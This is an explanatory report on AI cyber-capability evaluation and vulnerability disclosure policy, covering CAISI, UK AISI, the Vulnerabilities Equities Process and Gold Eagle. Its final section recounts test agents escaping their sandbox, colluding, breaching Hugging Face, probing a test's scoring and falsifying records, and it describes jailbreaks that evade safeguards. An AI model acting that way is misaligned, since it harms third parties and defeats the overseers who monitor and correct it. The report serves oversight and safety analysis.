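Confidentiality may get the government better access as well. A company that can refuse a review is more likely to hand over an unreleased model if its rivals won't read the results. A former official who had seen a May draft told CyberScoop that the draft was meant to allow more robust government testing than earlier models had received. If testers find that a model can break into hospital software, a few weeks' warning could let the vendor fix the software before the model spreads.

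These are arguments for keeping the classified test results secret, but they don't give CAISI a reason to stop publishing the results of its own unclassified tests, particularly on models that never go through the American review.

### CAISI resumes publication

The halt was short. On 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's story, NIST released a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A joint report with UK AISI on Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. A third report, on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came out on 17 September.

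CAISI therefore published three model reports in two months, after publishing three between September 2025 and May 2026. The gap around the halt was not unusually long. Eleven weeks passed between the reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, compared with 20 weeks between the two reports before that. Judging by the public record, the halt may have delayed very little.

But the new reports are all about Chinese models. As of early December, NIST had listed no report devoted to an American model since the order, although it had listed general guidance, such as a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Its job includes leading "unclassified evaluations", according to NIST's *Center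 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This suggests a lasting division of labour, with the NSA in charge of the classified tests.

### What one report told its readers

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of what the public would lose from a permanent ban. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and that it was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

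The report also corrected the developer's account, which would help businesses choosing between models. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself and that the model could not have seen in training.

A security team would care more about the safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tasks that required building an exploit. Someone who downloads the model can remove its refusals anyway.

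An appendix compares it with American models on two tests. In ExploitBench, a model receives a vulnerable version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The other test consists of difficult hacking puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Hacking puzzles solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
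| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Five weeks after officials reportedly stopped publication over fears about models like Mythos, CAISI published Mythos Preview's hacking scores. It had tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities. Presumably someone in the administration had concluded that scores like these were safe to release, as Budd had believed all along.

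Other people can also use such figures. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* used the later Kimi K3 results to support a theory that Moonshot had trained its model on Claude's answers. Claude blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model that copied it would learn ordinary skills better than hacking. The theory is plausible but far from proven. Independent results are also useful when a competitor reports a model's weaknesses. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells a rival model, so readers have good reason to want CAISI's assessment as well.

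### What UK AISI publishes about American models

UK AISI reports on American models directly. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network that testers build for a model to attack. Both OpenAI models broke into this one without help in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

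UK AISI also gave reasons to discount the result. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended. But the network was hardened and contained no planted way in. A company's security chief can learn from this that a well-configured network may not stop an attacker with such a model if nobody is watching it, and that at $168 a run the attacker can afford to keep trying.

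Nobody could learn how to break in from those figures. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows in more detail what the testers publish and what they withhold. It describes a simulated attack with 32 steps on a network of about 20 machines. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The two agencies left out the network's weaknesses, the commands the model ran and the transcripts. They published the report four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let people download the model, so defenders got a little warning.

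Secrecy explains only part of the difference between the two countries, so letting CAISI publish everything wouldn't close the gap. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The developers' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found.

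### Can results be separated from methods?

A success rate, a cost and a list of test conditions contain no attack code, so publishing them creates almost no data hazard in Bostrom's sense. They can still draw attention to a dangerous tool. A criminal who reads that GLM-5.2 is the best free model for hacking, and that it will write exploits if the request doesn't sound malicious, has learned something useful. But he could probably have learned it in an afternoon by trying the model, while a hospital is unlikely to test it.

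The harder problem is that outsiders can't easily check the results when the methods are left out. UK AISI reported that both Astra models did original security research during the test. Outsiders would need to see the exploit or the transcript to judge how original that research was, but an attacker would want those too.

Tests built from old bugs avoid some of this trouble. ExploitBench is public and uses 41 patched vulnerabilities, so other researchers can repeat the test on GLM-5.2 without creating a new danger. They don't have the version of Mythos Preview with its safeguards switched off, so they can't repeat the test on it in the same way and have to trust the testers for the American models.

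Publication at least lets outsiders notice when the testers disagree. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July assessment and 24% in the joint report with UK AISI. The difference is small and probably comes from how the agencies ran the test, but nobody outside government could have asked about it if the scores had been classified.

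## Gold Eagle and how the US government tells companies at risk

Executive Order 14409 also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, a body that receives reports of software vulnerabilities, checks them and passes them to people who can act on them. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle in July 2026. US agencies already had a procedure for deciding whether to tell a vendor about a flaw, but they designed it for flaws they might want to use themselves.

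### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The NSA looks for flaws in software to spy on foreign computers, but the same software usually runs on American ones. If the agency tells the vendor about a flaw, the vendor can patch it for everyone, but the NSA loses a way to get into its targets' computers. US agencies settle such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means each agency's interests in a flaw.

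The charter is the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). It replaced a 2010 policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *To Disclose or Not To Disclose* (2017). Ten bodies sit on the review board: the Departments of Defense, Justice, State, Treasury, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the White House budget office. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, serves as the board's secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. The health department isn't a permanent member but can take part if it shows an interest in a particular flaw.

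An agency that learns of a new, secret vulnerability submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. Other agencies normally have five business days to claim an interest. The board then considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value to spies, soldiers and police, and considers whether they could get the same information another way. It also considers relations with other countries and American companies' business. If the members can't agree, they vote. The vendor should hear about the flaw within seven business days of a decision to disclose it, where possible. Once a year, the board reviews any flaw it has kept secret.

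The default is to disclose a flaw, "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. But agencies can avoid the default by agreeing to keep a flaw secret when a foreign partner or private seller makes that a condition of supplying it. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

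### The dispute over Heartbleed

Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, shows why the procedure matters to people outside government. It let anyone on the internet make a vulnerable server send back pieces of its memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. The bug became public on 7 April 2014. Four days later Bloomberg News, citing two unnamed people, reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and used it to gather intelligence.

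The NSA denied this the same day. The ODNI said that no part of the government had known about Heartbleed before that month, and that any part that had known would have told OpenSSL's developers. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, later published a list of questions that officials ask before keeping a flaw secret. They included how likely the government was to notice someone else exploiting the flaw, and whether agencies could use it briefly before disclosing it.

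Bloomberg's account implies that the NSA left American banks and hospitals open to theft for two years, while the government's implies that its procedure was never tested. Because the evidence was classified, nobody outside the government could tell which account was right. Daniel's questions are sensible, but the public never sees how officials answer them for a particular flaw.

The government released the charter three years later, after more criticism. By then it had lost control of classified hacking tools that other people used in large-scale attacks (The Washington Times, 2017). Keeping a flaw secret is therefore risky even if nobody else rediscovers it, because someone can steal it.

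The government has published few results. According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, it disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years, so the government had probably kept about a quarter of them secret for a time. The appendix lists the number that vendors had patched as "unknown".

The public can't work out what share of flaws the government discloses, because the number submitted for review is classified. The number that agencies exclude from review is also classified. The journalist Kim Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, pointed out that the law requires a public appendix for each year back to 2018, but the ODNI had released only the one for 2023.

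AI makes the procedure look slow as well as secretive. An annual review made some sense when flaws were rarely rediscovered, as RAND estimated, but it makes much less sense now that two security companies have independently found the same flaw in PHP. The volume of findings has also grown, and by November Anthropic alone had reported about 130 times as many to open-source maintainers as the government disclosed in 2023.

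### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

Suppose a researcher uses an AI model to search an open-source library and finds a bug that affects the control software in water plants.

She can report it through VINCE, CERT/CC's platform. Reports now reach VINCE in two ways. CISA wants people to keep submitting traditional reports to it directly, while Gold Eagle takes in AI-enabled reports in bulk, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. A company that has had a break-in has to report it elsewhere.

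Software then checks the report and looks for duplicates, so if two people with similar models find the same bug, the maintainers should receive only one report. A report that meets the standards for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). CERT/CC's staff can then contact the vendor and coordinate as usual. CISA says its established disclosure standards still apply, so the 45-day default presumably does too.

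A senior official told reporters that a team of government and industry engineers decides which flaws are most urgent and helps fix them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The government also plans to look for flaws itself, using models including Anthropic's Mythos, and to keep participants from duplicating each other's scans.

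The last step is to warn the people who run the affected systems. At the launch, officials were still building a way to send them details without leaks. One route is through industry groups such as WaterISAC, which told its member water companies in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) that it was taking part and would pass on useful information. The water plant in the example might therefore hear from WaterISAC before CERT/CC publishes an advisory.

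In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris doubts that CERT/CC has the money for enough analysts to run a programme of this size. The article said that reports could wait weeks or months for review. CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure period starts only when it first tries to contact the vendor, so a bug that waits two months in the queue may stay secret for more than three, and the vendor can't work on it for the first two.

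Moussouris also argues, in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, that a central body can't set one order for installing patches that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. She is surely right that the final order should differ, but the government may know which product a foreign intelligence service is attacking this week, and a hospital would want to know that before deciding which patches to install first.

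Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thinks the validation problem is already a bit outdated because people using Mythos and similar models have become much better at rejecting false findings. He sees more value in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. The 2021 flaw in the logging tool Log4j supports his view, because no single vendor could have worked out for everyone what was affected. Commercial products often contained the tool without documenting it, so CISA and others spent months finding out, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

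### Who runs it, and who gets in

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle with help from CISA and the Pentagon, partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already briefed their chief executives in April. But the Treasury has little experience with bug hunters. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, pointed out that Congress had given CISA the job of raising awareness about vulnerabilities, and said the government should restaff the agency. Restaffing CISA seems right as a long-term plan, although which agency is formally in charge matters less if CERT/CC still does most of the work with vendors.

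Participation is voluntary. WaterISAC gave its members an email address for applications, but the White House published no criteria for admission with its announcement. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration did not name the participating companies at the launch, though Anthropic had said it would take part.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) listed what companies would need to know before joining. The announcement did not explain how long findings stay among participants, what details are released afterwards, or whether a software company may warn its own customers about a flaw it learns of through the programme. A restriction on warning customers could cause real trouble. Anthropic lifted a similar one on its Glasswing partners in May, after complaints.

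The public sees even less. When the White House (2026) announced the programme, it said Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" vulnerabilities but gave no numbers. There still appears to be no public count of reports received, flaws confirmed or patches installed. Such a count would give attackers almost no useful information, and Anthropic publishes one for its own findings. Moussouris urged the government to measure now how quickly people fix bugs, before the programme changes anything, because otherwise "nobody will know if it helped".

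Some critics would rather have no government clearinghouse. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues for decentralised disclosure led by the AI industry and cites Glasswing as a model. The private sector has moved quickly. Within a few weeks of Gold Eagle, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, Chainguard launched Athena with Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase, and IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell. But Glasswing only partly supports the case for private coordination, because Anthropic alone chose who got the model first, and most of the flaws it has reported to open-source maintainers have no known fix.

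The critics' argument about theft is better, because a database of unfixed software flaws would attract thieves, as would a store of unfixed jailbreaks. The private schemes carry the same risk on a smaller scale. The government could reduce this risk by deleting technical details once the vendor has them, but it has not said whether it does.

### Small firms and foreign users

Order 14409 directed CISA to help small organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including access to the most capable AI models where appropriate. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, former CISA official Bob Costello said the clearinghouse could "level the playing field" for operators that can't find or deal with new flaws alone.

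A warning is useful only to someone with time to act on it. A utility with one part-time technician may not belong to an industry group or know which software libraries its equipment contains. A dentist's office or a small shop is not ordinarily considered critical infrastructure, and will probably hear nothing until the vendor releases an update.

Foreign users are even further outside the system, which the announcement describes as built with open-source partners and "American critical infrastructure companies". Inside Privacy noted that CISA published its joint disclosure guide with Dutch and other foreign agencies a day after the launch. But the guide doesn't entitle a Dutch hospital to the warning an American one might get.

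Excluding people from early warnings puts them at a disadvantage, even though everyone eventually gets the patch. If Silvanovich is right about how quickly attackers can exploit a patch, a hospital that first hears about the problem on release day has to act before they do, without the time to prepare that a warned hospital had. Since large embargoes tend to leak, a reasonable compromise would be to share workarounds widely and the details of the flaw narrowly. The government has not published its rule, so outsiders can't tell whether it already does this.

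### Whether it covers flaws in AI models

The order refers only to "software vulnerabilities". That probably includes a prompt injection flaw like the one in GitLab, because the vendor can patch it, but probably not a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. In the official descriptions, AI companies take part mainly because their models find bugs in other people's code.

This omission is strange for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, because a jailbreak that makes a model write exploits for criminals may do more harm than most of the bugs in VINCE. There is a practical excuse, since Gold Eagle's staff can't distribute a patch that doesn't exist. But they could still make sure that every affected developer heard about the jailbreak, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their separate jailbreak clearinghouse to do.

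### Whether the government may keep a reported flaw

A company that reports an unfixed flaw to Gold Eagle may reasonably wonder whether the NSA will use it. The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA about the clearinghouse, and the NSA also runs the secretariat of the board that decides which flaws the government keeps secret. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, does not guarantee that every reported flaw will go to the vendor, and it does not ban using a flaw for spying in the meantime.

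As worded, the VEP charter applies whenever the government learns of a new vulnerability that isn't publicly known. That could include a flaw reported by an outside researcher, and it more clearly includes one that government staff find with an AI model while working for the clearinghouse.

The government would struggle to suppress an outside researcher's report, because she can tell the vendor herself or publish, and CERT/CC exists to get flaws fixed. A more likely danger is that an intelligence agency quietly uses the flaw during the embargo. Attackers can do a lot with a few weeks' notice, and the vendor would have no way of finding out.

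The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information offers some reassurance. Agencies may use what companies share under it only for listed purposes, chiefly defending computers, preventing serious harm and prosecuting certain crimes. Gathering foreign intelligence is not on the list. But this restriction would not cover flaws the government found by itself, and it is uncertain how it applies to every report that reaches VINCE. The government would give up little by issuing a short public statement that Gold Eagle reports are off limits for offensive use, and doing so would probably bring in more reports.

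### The 2015 information-sharing law

Companies worry about legal risk as well as spies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (which has the same initials as the agency CISA) protects companies from lawsuits when they share threat information or defensive measures in the way the law sets out. It also protects competitors from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security, keeps the shared information confidential and limits how regulators can use it. Without these protections, if a company told the government about an unfixed flaw in its own product, that information might later be used against it in court.

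Shane Barney, the security chief at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that the government had said little about what protection a company would get for reporting voluntarily. The Wiley Rein alert also advised companies to check with counsel if they weren't sure the law covered everything they might do in Gold Eagle. A contract with the programme might fill some gaps, but it couldn't bind a third party who wanted to sue.

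At the launch, a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the law expire on 30 September 2026. Congress later extended it to 11 December in a temporary spending bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The law had briefly lapsed a year earlier during a government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). A temporary extension in February had moved its expiry to September.

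The administration wants to renew the cyber threat-sharing law for ten years, and banks, utilities and other industries have asked for protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Repeated short extensions are better than a lapse, but a company deciding in early December whether to build its disclosure process around Gold Eagle could count on the law for only a few more days.

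### An earlier plan for reporting dangerous capabilities

Gold Eagle receives reports of the bugs that a model finds, but it has no stated role in receiving reports that a new model has become good at finding them. Anthropic knew roughly that about Mythos Preview before announcing it. In 2024, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed a clearinghouse for reports of such capabilities in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. A dual-use capability is one that can help both attackers and defenders.

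Under the plan, AI developers and others who find evidence of such a capability would report it to a coordinator through voluntary channels, mandatory ones or both. The coordinator would pass the important reports to defenders in government and industry, to give them as much time as possible to investigate and prepare before the capability spreads. The plan also covers threats to public safety other than hacking.

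If the coordinator had existed in the spring of 2026, it could have helped decide which hospitals, banks and software projects needed to know about Mythos Preview. Instead, Anthropic chose its partners, and two officials invited the heads of some large banks to a meeting. The voluntary review in Order 14409 comes closest to the proposal, but it covers only hacking ability, and the government does not have to warn anyone it leaves out.

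The proposal's warnings would give defenders no specific flaw to fix, a problem Gold Eagle mostly avoids. A vendor can patch a bug, but a hospital that learns that models will soon be better at breaking into hospitals can only speed up work it should be doing anyway. The warning may also encourage rival developers and attackers to seek the same ability. This is a reason to tell defenders what to prepare for without explaining how the model carries out the attacks.

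Developers also need to be willing to report. In June the administration forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and its Mythos models offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later. A developer that saw this has a reason to report a dangerous capability late and vaguely, and a purely voluntary system would let it do so.

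## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and the demand for full records

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. It said Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses and hashes of malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Notification helps the victims Anthropic knew about, but any it had missed couldn't use the report to discover the break-in. Outsiders also couldn't check Anthropic's figures. A day after publication, the company corrected the attack's reported speed from thousands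 of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The same dispute arose again on a larger scale in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to get a passing score on the test, and many of them cooperated although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

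### How the public account changed

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. The company said an autonomous AI system had entered part of its infrastructure, reached some internal datasets and obtained several credentials. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets. It didn't know which AI model the attacker had used and was still checking whether the attack had reached customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens.

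This was a good first notice because it came quickly, gave users steps to take and admitted what the company didn't know. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, also thinks its level of certainty was right, but warns against reading too much into such findings. Some data may still have been taken even if investigators see no bulk copying in the logs they reviewed.

Hugging Face also complained about AI companies. Its staff had tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but safeguards meant to keep dangerous information from attackers blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that CAISI assessed a day later.

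On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned a more capable, unreleased model. It said the models had used a zero-day in another company's software, which it did not name. It also said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was accurate, but OpenAI did not explain until its later technical report that the alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's notice.

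OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the affair.

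Hugging Face published a long technical reconstruction on 27 July. The company dated the attack to 9–13 July and counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. It also named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the commercial models that had refused to help. OpenAI responded a day later with seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). It newly disclosed that the flawed software was Artifactory, made by JFrog, and that the agents had also accessed four accounts on four other services.

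Hugging Face corrected its reconstruction on 29 July to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal, a cloud computing company. The agents had used a program that one of Modal's customers had left unprotected. The correction mattered to Modal's other customers, who might otherwise have feared for their own data.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. It said agents had been communicating without permission since May and had continued to attack OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and an outside team published a separate investigation.

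The technical report's most important addition was a list of missed warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

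The report also corrected what people had inferred from earlier accounts. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) had dated the first escape to between 11 and 13 July, at least three days too late even without counting the May episode. OpenAI had said on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. This remained true, but the August report added that a different internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, had taken part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

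### What Toner, Schulman and Delangue asked for

Much of the pressure for these later releases came in the days after OpenAI's admission. Helen Toner, the director of CSET and a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". She also wanted all AI companies to reveal more about how they use AI internally (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). This second demand was sensible because the main model in the breach was never going to be released, so a rule covering only pre-release tests might never have applied to it.

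John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at the startup Thinking Machines, asked the company to publish a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether a top-level agent had known about the hacking, or whether its subagents' goals had drifted from its own. He also asked how the agent had justified what it did.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, met OpenAI's executives and then made his requests public on 25 July. He asked them to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences. He argued that an unprecedented event deserved an unprecedented response. OpenAI had already given Hugging Face access to its models for defensive work, but Delangue wanted the wider industry to benefit too.

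A good technical report could meet most of Toner's and Delangue's requests for information. Schulman's questions about the agents' reasoning were harder to answer in a report, because the company would have to decide which passages mattered when summarising it. To answer them, the company had to either publish the transcripts or let someone independent read them.

OpenAI chose the second option. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had posted a 13-point list of unanswered questions, including whether the models had colluded. Within about a week, OpenAI had let him in to look for answers.

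### Six days at OpenAI

Greenblatt worked with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three visits to OpenAI's offices totaling six days. The team accepted no payment, although it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It interviewed nine researchers but couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down.

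OpenAI originally planned only the first visit. What the investigators could see changed greatly over the three:

| Visit | Transcripts available | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 | Too much doubt about the data for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete set, which also showed that agents had altered some records |

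OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To check how much this search had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages that agents had sent each other. Fifteen were about Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the senders of only three in the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and estimated that the early transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

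For the last visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent that had used the main shared message board. The investigators took another random sample of 100 messages and traced 99 to agents in the enlarged set. With one miss in 100, the share of messages from missing agents is below about 5%, at 95% confidence. Some transcripts also had gaps, so the set contained a little over 90% of the activity.

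This is probably the best argument for outside scrutiny in the case. Nobody has shown that OpenAI meant to hide the other 70%, and its own staff may not have known how much was missing. But a report based on the first set could have been honest and still misleading. The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August and had offered to publish without it if they could explain the limits. OpenAI initially accepted because collecting everything would take time. The more complete report exists because the company later changed its mind, which the arrangement did not require it to do.

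The investigators had the transcripts but couldn't read most of them, because there were over a thousand and many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). So they had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and pick out passages for them to check. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

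GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. METR found no case in which it lied during the analysis, but couldn't rule out that it had. A model from another developer would have been more independent, but OpenAI would probably have hesitated to give its secret records to a competitor's model.

The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of them, about 7%. All the examples investigators found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful falsifications would have been harder to find. OpenAI had also copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained the ability to edit it, though METR thought significant tampering with the messages was unlikely. Future investigations would have more reliable evidence if developers kept their logs where agents couldn't reach them.

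### What the outside investigation added

OpenAI's first announcement described "models" pursuing a narrow testing goal. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and estimated that 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of those involved were copies of the unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

This partly answered Schulman. He had imagined a top-level agent in charge of subagents, but these agents had started as separate runs, and some became coordinators later. In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside the assigned task. One justified continuing by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

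Perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks in the test, ExploitGym, really were impossible to solve in the permitted way, though its designers had not intended this. OpenAI says in its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

METR and OpenAI emphasised different motives for the agents' behaviour. OpenAI said in July that the agents wanted the answers to the test, and in August it still called looking up solutions a primary driver. METR concluded that most of them wanted to learn how the test was scored. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scoring, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. An AI model assigned these labels, and the investigators had no time to check them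 carefully, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But the distinction matters for prevention, because hiding the answers does little to stop an agent that wants to deceive the scorer.

The two accounts also give different impressions of the agents' restraint. OpenAI's summary quotes several agents that refused to take part or objected to particular tactics, and concludes that some ethical boundaries could remain active. METR describes similar cases, but also reports that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack. It found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. A reader who saw only OpenAI's examples would probably think refusal was much more common than it was.

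### Who set the terms

OpenAI had a lot of control over the investigation. It set the period in scope, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the records the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents and their behaviour. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed.

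They also agreed that the team would not examine certain questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security damage extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for answers to these questions.

For example, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but OpenAI also says that it improved a monitor for its review using what it had learned from the incident. A monitor tuned to a known attack should be good at detecting that attack, so the claim is weaker evidence that the system would detect the next one. An outside team could have tested this if it had been in scope.

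OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report except a high-level description of the scope and terms. It commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and a harsh report might discourage the next company from inviting outside investigators. The investigators were unusually candid in admitting that these considerations had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they said they stood by their substantive conclusions. Their admission gives readers reason to suspect that the report's tone is milder than it would otherwise have been.

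The three outsiders defend the arrangement as having worked better than the likely alternative. OpenAI let them in while its own investigation was still going on, answered their questions, gave them more data when they asked and let them read the transcripts unredacted. They called this an excellent precedent, and they are right that it is a large improvement on having no outsiders read the transcripts. It would be a poor precedent, though, if other companies copied the scope and the right to redact but allowed only the first two-day visit.

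### What the redactions protected

The redactions let outsiders compare what OpenAI withheld with the reasons for withholding it. Most of those that METR explains concern intellectual property:

| What OpenAI withheld or limited | Reason | Who mainly benefited |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning beyond 30 excerpts | Intellectual property | OpenAI |
| Some details of how it trained and used the research model | Intellectual property | OpenAI |
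| The number of certain resets in the test environment, and some details of how they worked | Intellectual property | OpenAI |
| Names of some outside services | Nobody had publicly linked them to the incident | The services |
| The name of the flawed software, until 28 July | The vendor was still working on a fix | The software's users |

Withholding the software's name was the clearest case of protecting the public, because naming a product with an unfixed flaw would have told attackers where to look. Forlini noticed that Hugging Face had also left Artifactory out of its reconstruction, and took this as proof that the companies needed to disclose more. The omission was sensible, though the reason for it soon no longer applied.

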